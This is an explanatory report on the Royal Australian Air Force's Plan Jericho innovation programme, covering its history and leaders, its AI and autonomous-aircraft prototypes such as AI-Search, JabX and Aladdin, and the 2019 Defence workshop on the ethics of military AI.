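# Plan Jericho: the Royal Australian Air Force's innovation programme and its work on military AI

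## What is Plan Jericho, and who has led it?

Plan Jericho is the innovation programme of the Royal Australian Air Force (RAAF). The RAAF launched it in February 2015 as a ten-year plan to change how the whole service fought, trained and bought equipment. Now called Jericho Disruptive Innovation, it is a team that builds and tests prototypes, including autonomous aircraft and artificial intelligence (AI) tools.

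The RAAF is part of the Australian Defence Force (ADF), along with the Navy and Army. Australians use "Defence" to mean the ADF and the Department of Defence together. The Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG) is the department's research arm. In 2019, Jericho, DSTG and the Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre (TASDCRC) ran a workshop on the ethics of military AI. TASDCRC is a government-funded body that links Defence, industry and universities.

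### New aircraft, old organisation

By 2015 the RAAF was renewing much of its fleet at once. The E-7A Wedgetail, a flying radar and control post, was already in service. The F-35A fighter, the P-8A Poseidon patrol aircraft, the EA-18G Growler for electronic attack and the MQ-4C Triton surveillance drone were to follow. These aircraft collect more data than the RAAF had ever handled, and much of their value comes from sharing it. Planners use the term "fifth-generation force" for an air force built around aircraft such as the F-35 that share sensor data with each other and with ships and land forces.

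The Royal Australian Air Force set out the plan in a short brochure, *Plan Jericho*. In it, Air Marshal Geoff Brown, then Chief of Air Force, warned that owning the F-35A would not by itself give Australia a fifth-generation capability. He said the service's means of processing, distributing and protecting data had to match its new aircraft.

The RAAF had recently sent fighters, tankers, transports and a Wedgetail to the Middle East as a single package, but Air Vice-Marshal Gavin Turnbull, who commanded the RAAF's operational forces, admitted that they were "not that integrated". He told the defence analyst Robbin Laird, in *Plan Jericho*, a collection of interviews and essays on the programme, that the aircraft could not yet all take an equal part in finding, targeting and engaging an enemy.

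Purchasing was a separate problem. Brown told Laird that disputes over specifications had held up the Wedgetail until Brown decided to hand it to its crews, who sometimes worked around a supposed limitation in two days. The KC-30A tanker likewise went to the Middle East when it could refuel other aircraft by hose but not yet by rigid boom. Brown and the plan's first directors concluded that the air force should field equipment early and let its users decide what to fix.

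The name "Plan Jericho" alludes to breaking down walls and freeing people to think, according to *RAAF's Plan Jericho* (2018), a paper that RAAF squadron leader Samuel Barnes wrote for the Canadian Forces College.

### The plan and its 16 streams of work

Brown had promised the plan in May 2014 and released it in Melbourne on 23 February 2015, the day before the Australian International Airshow at Avalon, though later accounts usually place the launch at the show itself. The brochure set out three themes and a vision of a force that would be "agile and adaptive, fully immersed in the information age, and truly joint".

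The first theme was to harness the combat potential of an integrated force, through new operating concepts and training that mixes live flying with simulation. The second was to develop an innovative and empowered workforce, which meant giving junior staff resources and accepting some risk. The third was to change how the RAAF acquires and sustains equipment, replacing rare, large upgrades with frequent, small ones. Barnes treats the second and third themes as means to the first. The brochure supports that reading, since nearly everything in it relates to aircraft, ships and soldiers fighting as one system.

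A brochure of this kind commits nobody to much. The detail came in the Royal Australian Air Force's *Plan JERICHO Program of Work*, whose second edition appeared in 2016. It added three guiding principles:

- "Top-down design meets bottom-up innovation": headquarters sets the overall design, and people in squadrons and workshops supply many of the solutions.
- "Strategy-led: a compass not a map": the RAAF picks a direction and corrects its course, since nobody can fix a reliable milestone ten or fifteen years ahead.
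- "Combat mission focused": an initiative must have a tangible and lasting effect on what the Air Force does in operations.

The RAAF used a gap analysis to decide what work Plan Jericho would include. In July 2015 it issued a concept of operations describing how it would fight in 2025. Staff then looked for whatever might prevent that, identified more than 100 possible remedies and grouped them into projects, of which there were 16 by the second edition. Each project had a named owner, a start date and a deadline, and most were to be funded from existing budgets.

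Project 3 set up an Air Warfare Centre to develop tactics across all aircraft types and receive ideas from the squadrons. The RAAF wanted it fully working by 2020. Project 7, integrated fire control, was technically harder. It was meant to let aircraft, ships and land units share sensor data precise enough to aim a weapon, so that one could detect a target and another engage it. Its owner had seven years to complete it. Project 16, on education and training, was added in the second edition. Barnes writes that the planners had not at first seen professional education as a driver of innovation.

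Katherine Ziesing reviewed Plan Jericho's first two years, stream by stream, in *Australian Defence Magazine* in February 2017. The most tangible results were in communications. Passengers on C-17 transports could use wi-fi and satellite links on the way to an operation, and Wedgetail crews had gained a long-range chat system. The Air Warfare Centre had begun work in January 2016, and crews in Australian simulators had joined coalition exercises.

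Other streams had produced mainly documents. The integrated fire control stream had a concept brief, written jointly with the Navy. The plan for the security project had not yet been signed, and the RAAF meant to close Project 14, on managing capabilities, because a Defence-wide reform would absorb it. Spending on the programme of work in 2015–16 was A$15.497 million, which is very small compared with the price of the aircraft. Two years is early to judge projects with deadlines of up to seven years, but the entries read like internal status notes and record much more activity than change in how the force fights.

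Ziesing's most detailed example is about purchasing. The RAAF was late in fitting its Hawk 127 training jets with ADS-B, which civil rules required and which broadcasts an aircraft's position. It would normally have written its requirements alone and then asked companies to bid. In June 2016 the Jericho team instead brought the companies together with a pilot, the aircraft's chief engineer and the civil aviation regulator for four days at the University of Technology Sydney. A request for tender went out within three days of the workshop, and after three months four companies were ready to build prototypes under BAE Systems. Wing Commander Jerome Reid, who led Jericho's work with industry, estimated that the usual process would have taken most of two years to reach that point.

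Barnes adds that the specification ran to ten pages, that the projected time for the whole purchase fell from six years to three, and that Defence expected to save 30 to 50 per cent. The time and savings figures are forecasts, and neither Ziesing nor Barnes reports a finished upgrade. The months saved before the prototype stage are better evidence, but they come from one modest piece of equipment. Both writers note that the method does not suit every purchase.

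### The people in charge

To help set up Jericho, Brown turned to John Blackburn, a reservist who had retired as an air vice-marshal in 2008 and was deputy chairman of the Sir Richard Williams Foundation, an air power think tank. The Second Line of Defense's *Plan Jericho* (2015) reports the method Blackburn described at a symposium in Copenhagen that April. It began with a "narrative" explaining what a fifth-generation force could do, followed by an outline of how its parts would operate together. The planners would then draw up a roadmap for each capability to expose gaps, and finally rank the shared links between capabilities by how much damage a delay to each would cause. The programme of work followed much the same steps, from concept to gaps to projects.

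The first directors were two group captains (equivalent to army colonels), Robert Chipman and Andrew "Jake" Campbell. Chipman was a fighter pilot who had just commanded the RAAF's air task unit in the Middle East. Campbell came from maritime patrol and intelligence. They told Laird that the RAAF had chosen this arrangement at a seminar in late 2014. Participants thought generals moved on too quickly to carry through a change of culture, so the leaders had to be more junior, with one from each of two professional cultures that needed to work together. The pair reported to the Deputy Chief of Air Force and the Air Commander, with no one-star officer in between. They emphasised speed, saying that the RAAF changed things quickly on operations and that they wanted it to do the same at home.

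Chipman, Jericho's first co-director, rose furthest. According to the Australian Department of Defence's official biography, *Air Marshal Robert Chipman AO CSC*, he was promoted in 2019 and became military representative to NATO and the European Union, then Head of Military Strategic Commitments in January 2021. In July 2022 he became Chief of Air Force, leading the service that Jericho was created to change. He became Vice Chief of the Defence Force, the ADF's second most senior post, on 9 July 2024. That post was not among the senior changes listed in the department's *Appointment of leadership positions in the Australian Defence Force* (2026), which the government announced in April for July. Campbell retired as an air commodore.

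Ziesing's review quotes both directors of the time, Campbell and Group Captain Pete Mitchell, though Campbell had moved to a new posting as an air commodore before it was published. Mitchell stressed the role of bottom-up ideas, saying that more than 40 of Jericho's activities had started as suggestions from around the Air Force. Mitchell also wanted Defence to use its regular purchasing process to decide which projects suited the quick method tried on the Hawk.

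Reid, by then a group captain, was director in 2019. Two years earlier, Reid had told Ziesing that the RAAF was very good at incremental improvement but not so good at disruptive innovation, which carries more risk and may replace a way of working altogether. Disruptive innovation became the centre of the programme. In *At the Edge*, a set of slides shown at a London arms fair, Reid and Holt (2019) wrote of people leading "disruptive transformational innovation" and warned that the fast spread of new technology would upset older ideas of how to keep a military edge.

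Group Captain Michael Burgess-Orton was director in March 2023 and chaired a symposium panel that month on getting equipment into service faster (Royal Australian Air Force, 2023). Group Captain Jesse Laroche, who had worked on the team as a wing commander in early 2018, was director by March 2025. Laroche told the Australian Department of Defence (2025) that the programme's task was now to answer the challenges of the National Defence Strategy, the government's main statement of defence policy. Laroche said one line of effort was digital enhancement and the integration of AI.

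It is less clear who directs Jericho in late 2026. In a March 2026 speech to an air and space power conference, the Chief of Air Force mentioned Laroche as an earlier speaker but did not state Laroche's post (Royal Australian Air Force, 2026). A May article on the team's work quotes Wing Commander Keirin Joyce, Deputy Director Disruptive Experimentation, but does not name a director (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). Laroche is the latest director whose tenure these records confirm.

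### From a plan for the whole force to an experimentation team

The programme changed its name from Plan Jericho to Jericho Disruptive Innovation between 2019 and 2023. The Australian Department of Defence (2019) still used the old name in May 2019, when it announced a sensing laboratory with the University of Sydney. The new name was in use by the symposium of March 2023. In May 2023 the Australian Department of Defence (2023) described the programme's staff as innovation specialists who bring emerging technologies into the force.

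The structure of the original plan partly explains the change of purpose. In 2016 Jericho consisted of the 16 projects, the ideas from below, and a series of demonstrations called Jericho Dawn. Commanders elsewhere in the Air Force owned the projects from the start and would finish them or fold them into ordinary business, as happened with Project 14. The Air Warfare Centre was due to take over the tactical and operational side of Jericho Dawn by the end of 2016. As these pieces moved out, the central team kept the work of trying technologies that might fail, which had no other natural owner. The plan's horizon had always been 2025, which also contributed to the change. Both explanations are inferred from the documents, as Defence's ten-year account records the new name but gives no reason for it.

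*Air Force innovation with Responsible AI* (Chris Cubbage, 2025) lists the current lines of effort as digital enhancement, disruptive experimentation and rapid capability development. The first now includes AI, and Joyce's title suggests that the second has its own deputy director. The third partly reflects the 2015 complaint about slow purchasing. The programme is no longer presented as a redesign of the whole service, including its personnel system and security rules. Chipman, looking back at the 2025 airshow, called Jericho a "brand" that gave innovation in the Air Force a central point, a more modest description than the 2015 brochure's.

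### Jericho among Defence's innovation bodies

*Accelerating Asymmetric Advantage*, the Australian Department of Defence's 2024 innovation strategy, lists Jericho as one of six innovation teams. The others are DSTG, the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator (ASCA), Warfare Innovation Navy, the Army's office for robotics and autonomous systems, and the Innovation and Experimentation Group. DSTG and ASCA serve all of Defence, while Jericho belongs to the Air Force.

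An Air Force network called EDGY also looks for ideas at individual bases, in keeping with the "bottom-up innovation" of the 2016 principles. The Australian Department of Defence's *EDGY Air Force sets tone for 2025* (2025) describes a week of training for EDGY representatives from eight bases, including lessons on running a local innovation laboratory.

In August 2026 the government replaced the 2024 strategy. Carly Page's *Australia puts speed ahead of perfection in new defence technology strategy* (2026) describes the new one as a ten-year plan to overhaul how Australia develops and buys military technology, the subject of Jericho's third theme in 2015. The official summary of the Australian Department of Defence's *2026 Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) lists six priorities: long-range fires and hypersonic weapons, high-energy lasers, autonomous systems, quantum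 technologies, AI and undersea warfare. The summary assigns Jericho no role, and Cyber Daily's launch report, *Artificial intelligence a key area of Australia's 2026 Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), does not mention the team.

A short summary and a news report probably wouldn't mention every team, so Jericho's absence from them is weak evidence that it has lost standing. Its work fits the priorities well enough. Jericho works mainly on autonomous systems and AI, and Cubbage saw high-energy lasers among the technologies that it and its partners showed at Avalon in 2025. Admiral Mark Hammond, the new Chief of the Defence Force, said at the launch that the strategy would encourage rapid experimentation and a willingness to "fail fast". In its programme of work ten years earlier, Jericho had asked the Air Force to accept failure as a normal part of innovation.

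## What AI and autonomous systems has Jericho built, and how well do they work?

Jericho's best-documented AI and autonomy projects are a search-and-rescue detector, a university sensing laboratory, a light aircraft that flies itself and a cargo drone that launches from a transport plane. Each has produced a prototype that worked in at least one test. No public record shows that any has entered service, and almost all the evidence comes from Defence or its partners.

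### The turn to augmented intelligence

By May 2019 the Australian Department of Defence (2019) was calling Jericho the RAAF's project to develop "augmented intelligence", which means using machines to improve people's decisions rather than to replace the people who make them.

Reid and Group Captain Lyle Holt explained the idea later that year in their slides for DSEI, the London arms fair. They argued that machines can process more information than people and find patterns in it faster, while people are better at handling ambiguity, imagining alternatives and judging what events mean to others. The RAAF would seek its advantage by combining the two. They also said that people raised in a free society would bring more creativity to this combination, but their slides offer no evidence for that claim.

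The slides list "early investment in artificial intelligence" among the themes of the RAAF's leaders, but give no sums or dates. The slides set out four areas: advanced sensors, AI and machine learning, a "combat cloud" to share data and resources across the force, and research into how people and machines work best together. Machine learning software derives its rules from examples, so a programmer doesn't have to write each one. One proposal was a "digital chief of staff", which would find and filter information while the commander made the decisions.

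### AI-Search: spotting a life raft from the air

Searching for survivors at sea is tiring and depends heavily on eyesight. AI-Search was meant to help by using machine-learning software to detect life rafts and other vessels in video. Its portable camera and processor could turn almost any aircraft, vehicle or boat into a search platform.

Lieutenant Harry Hubbert of the Navy's innovation branch developed the software, which took two weeks according to Shephard Media's *RAAF looks at AI for low-cost SAR*. He trained it on footage of life rafts, lifeboats and safety equipment filmed from a C-27J Spartan transport over the Tamar River in Tasmania. Defense.info's *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of the ADF’s Search and Save Capabilities* quotes an assessment that this first flight "worked brilliantly". But the flight gathered training data, so its success doesn't show how well the software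 detects objects in new scenes.

A second flight, off Stradbroke Island in Queensland, was a better test. The team mounted GoPro cameras in a C-27J and ran two algorithms together to raise the chance of a detection. Hubbert had trained the system to look for an orange top, but the raft was floating upside down with its black underside showing. Contact's *Artificial intelligence proves better than human in search and rescue* (2020) reported that AI-Search still detected the raft 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people, and raised no false alarms. It missed the raft when the black underside contrasted little with dark water.

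The system found an object that looked very different from its training examples, which is encouraging. The comparison with people is much weaker evidence, because Contact does not report how many passes the aircraft made or what counted as a detection. The human figure seems to rest on an estimate by the pilot, who was flying at the time and said the crew "barely saw it 50 per cent of the time". One flight without false alarms is also little evidence of how the detector would perform in a search lasting many hours, when whitecaps and debris could set it off repeatedly. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Airborne Search and Rescue* (Kitchener, 2020) gives the same figures in nearly the same words, but the Royal Australian Navy first published that article, so it is not independent confirmation.

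Wing Commander Michael Gan, then Jericho's AI lead, said the next phase would try other sensors and processors in a range of conditions, possibly on drones. Defence appears to have published no results from that phase. It is unclear whether the project ended or became part of something else.

### The Smart Sensing Laboratory

The RAAF funds the Jericho Smart Sensing Laboratory at the University of Sydney. The physicist Ben Eggleton leads the lab, which includes designers who tailor the prototypes to their users. Some of its sensors are meant to run on photonic chips, which carry signals as light instead of electric current. These chips are small, weigh little, use little power and resist electromagnetic interference, so they suit aircraft and satellites, according to the University of Sydney's *Jericho Smart Sensing Laboratory*.

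An early prototype, MANTIS, took three months to build during the COVID-19 pandemic. It puts two cameras side by side in a four-kilogram unit. The first is an ordinary camera, which takes whole pictures at fixed intervals and can miss what happens between them. The second is a neuromorphic, or event-based, camera, in which each pixel works independently and sends a signal only when something changes. A fast object therefore produces a rapid stream of signals along its path. Eggleton explained in the NSW Smart Sensing Network's *Sydney researchers develop high-tech sensing technology for Australian Defence* that machine-learning software then extracts features from that stream.

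The team tested MANTIS at a small-arms range at RAAF Base Richmond, filming rounds from a 9mm pistol and a 5.56mm rifle. The Australian Department of Defence (2021) reported "promising signs" that the sensor could predict the speed and path of very fast objects, but published no error figures. The range was also a favourable setting, because bullets there travel in a known direction past a still background. The developers want to mount MANTIS on aircraft, ships and vehicles. When the camera moves, the whole scene changes, so the software has to separate the target from the other signals.

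Defence said in 2021 that all three services would test MANTIS, but it does not seem to have released any results since. The laboratory has continued, and Eggleton Research Group's *5-year Milestone for JSSL* records its fifth anniversary. In a talk in May 2026, Eggleton's main example of a finished technology was a medical photonic radar that measures breathing and heart rate without touching the patient. The researchers tested it first on cane toads, as stand-ins for people, then patented it and formed a company to sell it. A related radar for detecting drones was still in development. The NSW Smart Sensing Network's *Smart sensing critical to Australia’s future security and resilience, NSSN Co-Director says* credits the medical radar to Eggleton's research team, so it may not be a product of the Jericho laboratory.

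### JabX: a light aircraft that flies itself

Jericho's most ambitious recent test was for Project Camel Train, a plan to fly uncrewed cargo aircraft of several sizes along dedicated corridors. The ADF wants to spread small teams across the airfields and coast of northern Australia, and supplying them with crewed transports would tie up scarce aircraft and pilots.

JabX, the project's long-range prototype, is a converted Jabiru J400, a four-seat aircraft that owners can build from a kit. The Brisbane company RFDesign supplied the avionics and a screen from which a person can supervise the mission. Jabiru's director, Michael Halloran, told Australian Flying that starting from an existing aircraft saved the time and cost of designing a new one and left room for a safety pilot during tests. Once the system has been shown to work, Jabiru hopes to move it to the JU30, a dedicated uncrewed freighter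 that would share 80 per cent of its design with the crewed aircraft. Halloran, whose company would sell the JU30, called that step "relatively straightforward".

On 20 May 2026 JabX flew from Archerfield Airport in Brisbane across regional New South Wales to Whyalla, South Australia, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Autonomous flight takes off*. The flight control system handled the take-off, navigation and landing. Rules for experimental aircraft required a safety pilot on board, who intervened once in 12 hours of flying, because of weather. A photo caption in the article gives the destination as Cultana, but Whyalla is more likely because the main text describes the landing there. Cultana is a military training area just outside the town, where Jericho held an exercise soon afterwards.

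Dougherty's *JabX uncrewed aircraft completes milestone long-haul flight from Brisbane to South Australia* places the flight in that exercise "last month", meaning June, probably because JabX was on display there. Defence's exact date is more credible. The Australian Department of Defence's *Sky’s the limit for aviator* (2026) gives the distance as "thousands of kilometres", but Brisbane and Whyalla are only about 1,600 kilometres apart in a straight line.

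The flight was an advance for the project. Flying Officer Patrick Phillips, its technical lead, said the team had never before been able to test the system that manages the aircraft over such a distance. But 12 hours is a small sample. If interventions occur at random, one in 12 hours is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one every two hours to one every few hundred hours. The reason for the intervention also matters, because northern Australia has a long season of tropical storms, and a cargo aircraft with nobody on board would have to avoid them by itself or rely on a remote operator.

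#### Automation, machine learning and detect-and-avoid

An autonomous aircraft such as JabX does not need machine learning to take off, follow a route and land, and Defence's accounts of JabX do not mention any. An automated flight control system can follow rules that engineers write in advance. It compares the aircraft's measured position, speed and attitude with the planned values and moves the controls to reduce the difference. AI-Search does depend on machine learning, because nobody can write rules that describe every possible appearance of a life raft. A flight controller is most likely to fail in conditions its designers did not plan for, while a learned detector is most likely to fail when a scene differs too much from its training examples.

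Pilots are expected to watch for other aircraft and keep clear of them. An uncrewed aircraft needs a system that does this instead, which engineers call detect-and-avoid. The system has to find the other aircraft, work out whether the two paths will come too close, and change course in time. Some aircraft broadcast their position, but the system also has to find those that do not.

In Project Arena, Jericho is working on collision avoidance with the Sydney company Mission Systems. Their Boobook radar is meant to detect other aircraft by day or night at a range of at least seven kilometres, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2026). The Jericho video *Building Safer Skies* explains that the radar sends its detections to the flight control computer, which steers the aircraft clear. Two light aircraft flying head-on at 200 kilometres an hour each would cover seven kilometres in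 about 63 seconds. That leaves time to turn, but an oncoming fast jet would leave much less.

The May flight probably did not test any of this. RFDesign's managing director, Seppo Saario, said JabX has a detect-and-avoid system that lets it operate safely in civilian airspace, but in July Dougherty reported that work to fit the Boobook radar had not begun. Saario may have meant a simpler system, but Defence does not describe one or report that JabX had to avoid another aircraft. The flight is good evidence that JabX can navigate automatically, but only weak evidence that it can fly safely around other aircraft.

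As of August 2026, Jericho's next planned step was to fly JabX without the safety pilot in regional South Australia. Defence does not appear to have announced such a flight since. According to the video, engineers first test each component on small drones and crewed aircraft, and add autonomy only as regulators allow it.

### Aladdin and the Jericho Dawn exercises

Jericho's field exercises have changed along with the programme. SLDinfo's *An Update on Plan Jericho From the Perspective of Jericho Dawn* (2016) describes a live-fire demonstration that the RAAF and the Army staged at Puckapunyal in Victoria on 18 March 2016. Its main technical test was an "airborne gateway" from the American company Northrop Grumman, carried on a business jet. Australian Aviation reported that the gateway translated between incompatible data links so that Super Hornet fighters, Tiger helicopters and a Wedgetail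 could share information. The aim then was to connect equipment that the ADF already owned, but by 2026 Jericho Dawn had become an annual flight test exercise for prototypes.

Jericho's centrepiece in 2026 was Aladdin (Air Launched Delivery Drone), a quadcopter meant to deliver up to 35 kilograms of supplies or equipment more accurately than a parachute can. Crew on a C-130J Hercules launched it by hand from the rear ramp, and it steadied itself in the air and landed safely. The drone and its load are separate modules, so other organisations can design their own cargo containers. In a rescue, Aladdin would drop through cloud or smoke, and its camera would then help guide it to the survivors.

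The launch most likely took place in June 2026. Defence Connect's *Aladdin air-launched delivery drone successfully deployed from C-130 aircraft*, published on 9 July, puts the exercise in the previous month. Kadidal's *Australia launches cargo UAV from C-130J Hercules* gives mid-July, but that can't be right, because the Australian Department of Defence's *A whole new world with Aladdin* (2026), published on 6 July, had already reported the launch.

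The launch showed that a quadcopter could recover its balance after leaving a fast-moving transport. Defence calls the delivery "pinpoint" but does not give the distance between Aladdin and its target, or the weight it carried. Wing Commander Paul Hay, who runs the project, says Aladdin can land parts on a moving ship, but Defence's reports do not describe such a landing.

Aladdin is also late. In May 2024, Hay hoped to land a load on a moving ship by mid-year and try a launch from a C-130 before the end of the year (Australian Department of Defence, 2024). The C-130 launch came about 18 months after that. Such a delay is ordinary for a new aircraft but awkward for a programme whose main promise is speed. Defence Connect's 2026 report repeated Hay's 2024 remarks about disaster relief word for word, which shows how closely the trade press follows Defence's own material.

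### From prototype to service

Reid and Holt described a process in which the Jericho team gives a simple working prototype to a few willing users. Defence then chooses between options such as sponsoring the prototype into service, paying for more development through the Defence Innovation Hub, and passing it to DSTG for further research. Jericho itself was never meant to buy equipment for the whole Air Force. Their slides show a "chasm" between early users, who want new technology at once, and the much larger group who will wait until it is proven.

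There is no public evidence that AI-Search, MANTIS, JabX or Aladdin has entered service, and no announcement that Defence has cancelled any of them. No audit, parliamentary answer or project budget for the four seems to be public, and Defence's announcements do not give their costs. A successful project might have moved to another unit under another name, and the ADF may keep some military uses secret. But Defence publicised all four as prototypes and would have had good reason to publicise their entry into service. AI-Search's last reported flight was six years ago, so it most likely did not enter service. JabX and Aladdin are too recent to judge.

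Australia's best-known autonomous military aircraft, the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, comes from a separate Boeing and RAAF programme in which Jericho has no documented part. Australian Aviation's *Ghost Bat executes first successful air-to-ground bomb attack* (2026) reports that the aircraft has now released a guided bomb.

Jericho's AI team has since focused on moving AI from trials into everyday use. Wing Commander Michael Moroney, its AI lead in 2025, told Cubbage that the Air Force was moving "from AI exploration to AI integration". Exploration means building a prototype to learn whether an idea works. Moroney said integration requires people who can manage and operate AI systems, suitable partners, and computing infrastructure that lets developers keep delivering new versions. He said that a few people in uniform could not do this alone, and that small Australian companies were doing much of the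 work alongside DSTG and Defence's data division.

Wing Commander Kate Conroy was the team's lead for AI assurance, which means gathering evidence, before and during use, that a system works as intended and stays within legal and ethical limits. Moroney wanted companies to start gathering this evidence early in development, with Conroy's help, so they would have it ready when they came to sell to Defence. For a detector like AI-Search, the evidence would include the number of trials, a definition of a detection, and results across different sea and light conditions, all of which the 2020 report left out.

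## How was the 2019 ethics workshop run, and what did it find?

Conroy's work with Jericho goes back to at least 2019. Then known as Kate Devitt, she was a scientist at DSTG and one of two lead planners of that year's ethics workshop. Her biography from ANZSOG, a school for public servants in Australia and New Zealand, gives her name as "Dr S. Kate Conroy (née Devitt)". A 2026 biography from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute lists her as lead author of the workshop's report. She now also manages the Australian AI Safety Institute.

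The workshop met in Canberra from 30 July to 1 August 2019. Participants posted ethical claims about military AI on a website and voted on them. The organisers then sorted the best-supported claims into five areas of inquiry, called facets: responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. The result is a good list of questions for anyone building military AI, but a much weaker guide to what the experts who attended believed, because only about half of them used the website and the organisers reworked its output afterwards.

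### Who organised the workshop, and why

*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020; hereafter the Method) traces the idea for the workshop to Jericho. In 2018, Jericho staff concluded that Defence needed a better understanding of the ethics of AI and a framework for developing and operating AI. They began planning a multidisciplinary workshop, and DSTG and the TASDCRC joined them in early 2019. Wing Commander Michael Gan, Jericho's AI lead on AI-Search, organised the Defence participants, and Devitt recruited the academics and scientists.

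Computerworld reported in August 2019 that the workshop was instead prompted by a five-year, $9 million study of ethical limits on autonomous weapons, led by Jai Galliott of the Australian Defence Force Academy. Galliott was among the workshop's speakers and facilitators, so the study may well have influenced it. But Gan was at Jericho during the planning, so the Method is the better source on who started the workshop.

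The organisers counted 104 attendees from 45 organisations. Philosophers, lawyers, officials and officers met at the Shine Dome with staff from BAE Systems, Thales and Boeing's Phantom Works. Group Captain Jerome Reid, then Jericho's director, spoke. The International Committee of the Red Cross sent a representative, but the list of organisations includes no group that campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons. *Ethical AI for Defence* (2019), an attendee's account on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist, reports a general view that the ethical issues were "significant but manageable". The writer found this unsurprising, given who had sponsored the event. Some attendees, however, doubted the value of AI altogether.

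The stated aim changed between the workshop and the report. On the workshop's last day, the Australian Department of Defence (2019) quoted Chief Defence Scientist Tanya Monro as saying the aim was to derive and analyse ethical principles for AI in Defence. A spokesperson told Computerworld that the workshop had produced draft principles and that a chapter of military doctrine would follow by the end of 2020. The Method has a 2020 copyright line but is dated January 2021. It states that the aim was to develop a practical methodology, and it proposes no set of principles. When the Australian Department of Defence (2021) released it on 16 February, it described the suggestions as "a starting point".

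Devitt and her co-authors explain that attendees had found existing AI principles to rest on different justifications and sometimes to contradict each other, so principles would achieve little without a method for applying them. The Strategist similarly argued that values such as privacy and safety are fairly easy to list, but their order of priority changes from one tool to the next, which is a good reason to prefer a method. Defence does not appear to have published the draft principles, so their content is unclear.

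### Eight contexts and four sessions

The organisers wanted to keep autonomous weapons from taking over the discussion, so they divided military AI into eight contexts and gave each one a table:

- Four dealt with combat: force application (attack), force protection, force sustainment (supply and support in the field) and situational understanding.
- Three dealt with work behind the lines: personnel, enterprise logistics and business processes.
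- The eighth was "other".

They adapted these from the ADF's six "warfighting functions", leaving out command. Devitt and her co-authors call this "somewhat controversial" and accept that AI may well affect command more than any other function. They argue that command overlaps with all the others and that a separate table would have confused civilians. Command is still one of the final 20 topics, but no group was assigned to work through how a headquarters would use AI, where many of the hardest questions about responsibility arise.

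Instead of defining AI, the organisers handed out examples for each context, from missile defences to chatbots that answer questions about policy. This kept the discussion broad, but two people could vote on the same claim with very different systems in mind. According to The Strategist, participants did, however, broadly agree that they were discussing "narrow" AI, built for particular tasks, and that AI with human-like general abilities was a long way off.

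Talks alternated with four working sessions. In each of the first three, every table discussed its context, identified an ethical problem, searched the internet for evidence and posted claims. The fourth was a wrap-up. In the first session, Tristan Perez of the TASDCRC set out types of decision, such as single choices and sequences of choices, and Wing Commander Julian Tattersall described the legal limits on military decisions. Fiona Kerr of the Neurotech Institute opened the second session, on how people think and behave when they work with machines. For the third, the philosopher Derek Leben summarised the principles that civilian bodies had proposed, and each table looked for evidence against them.

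Australian Defence Magazine's *Ethical technology* describes one group's discussion of health and logistics. If soldiers wear sensors linked to an evacuation drone, software might decide which casualty leaves the battlefield first, and the group considered whether a commander should be able to overrule it. The group also discussed a monitoring system that detects a deployed soldier's pregnancy before the soldier knows, and asked whom the system should tell and when (Australian Defence Magazine, 2021). Neither case involves a weapon, so the contexts the organisers chose widened the discussion as they had intended.

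### BetterBeliefs and its filter

Participants posted their claims on BetterBeliefs, a website that works somewhat like Reddit. Each post is a hypothesis, a simple statement that a reasonable person could accept or reject. The organisers gave the example that dogs should be the only companion animals allowed in the cabin on domestic flights. Other users vote each hypothesis up or down, attach links as evidence for or against it, and rate each piece of evidence with stars.

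Gan and Devitt told participants to post radical ideas and even ones they did not believe. The organisers also supplied some hypotheses adapted from *Ethically Aligned Design*, a 2019 set of guidelines from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). A prize went to the participant who did best on the quality and quantity of their evidence and on rating other people's. The site stayed open until 31 August, a month after the workshop.

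In all, 56 of the 104 attendees used it. They posted 84 hypotheses and 227 pieces of evidence, rated evidence 637 times and cast 964 votes. The Method calls the data "patchy" and notes that it lacks contributions from the speakers. The organisers then kept only the hypotheses that passed four tests:

- a "weight of evidence" above 7
- a "degree of belief" above 0.8
- more than 2 items of evidence
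- more than 11 contributors.

Degree of belief runs from 0 to 1, and the Method describes it as based on the proportion of users who agree. In an invented example with 12 voters, a hypothesis passes on belief if 10 agree, which gives a score of 10/12, or 0.83, but fails if only 9 agree, which gives 0.75.

The real test was probably a little stricter. Devitt, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian social platform for inclusive and evidence-based decision making*, explain that the site estimates belief with a statistical model that is cautious when votes are few. They print scores for nine hypotheses from an earlier event, and all nine fit this formula:

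(votes in favour + 1) ÷ (all votes + 2)

This amounts to adding one imaginary vote on each side. A hypothesis with 10 supporters out of 12 voters would then score 11/14, or 0.79, and fail, so it would need 11 supporters. Under either calculation, a hypothesis could pass with the support of 10 or 11 of the 104 attendees.

Weight of evidence is harder to interpret. It has no upper limit, rises with the amount and rated quality of supporting evidence, and is lowered towards zero by opposing evidence. Of the nine printed examples, each one scoring above 7 has an average rating of at least 3.7 stars, and each one scoring below 7 has 3.5 or less. A threshold of 7 therefore seems to select evidence that users thought was fairly good. Devitt, Pearce and colleagues say the underlying statistics are not public, so outsiders can't recalculate the scores.

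The data was thin. Hypotheses averaged about 11.5 votes and 2.7 items of evidence, close to the minimum of 12 contributors and 3 items needed to pass. A hypothesis could therefore fail because few people had contributed to it. The Method doesn't explain why the organisers chose these thresholds or list the hypotheses that passed.

The filter also favours claims that people agree on. A claim with strong evidence on both sides scores near zero for evidence, and a claim that splits the voters fails on belief. That makes sense for a company choosing between business ideas, but in ethics the divisive claims are often the ones that most need attention. The organisers left those claims for later study.

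The case for trusting the votes rests partly on Condorcet's jury theorem, which Devitt, Pearce and colleagues cite. It states that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. The Canberra voters were hardly independent, since they discussed each claim in small groups and used a site that displays how much support a claim already has. Web links also can't by themselves establish what an army ought to do, though they can support factual claims, such as that people trust computers too much.

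#### Devitt's interest in the platform

Devitt helped design BetterBeliefs at Queensland University of Technology and was chief executive of the company that licensed it from the university. The licence dates from 28 June 2019, about a month before the workshop. The Method declares this in an appendix. Devitt had told DSTG about the platform when she joined, DSTG's commercialisation office approved its use, and participants knew of her interest. Defence and its partners paid nothing for the trial, and her colleague Tamara Pearce handled any commercial questions.

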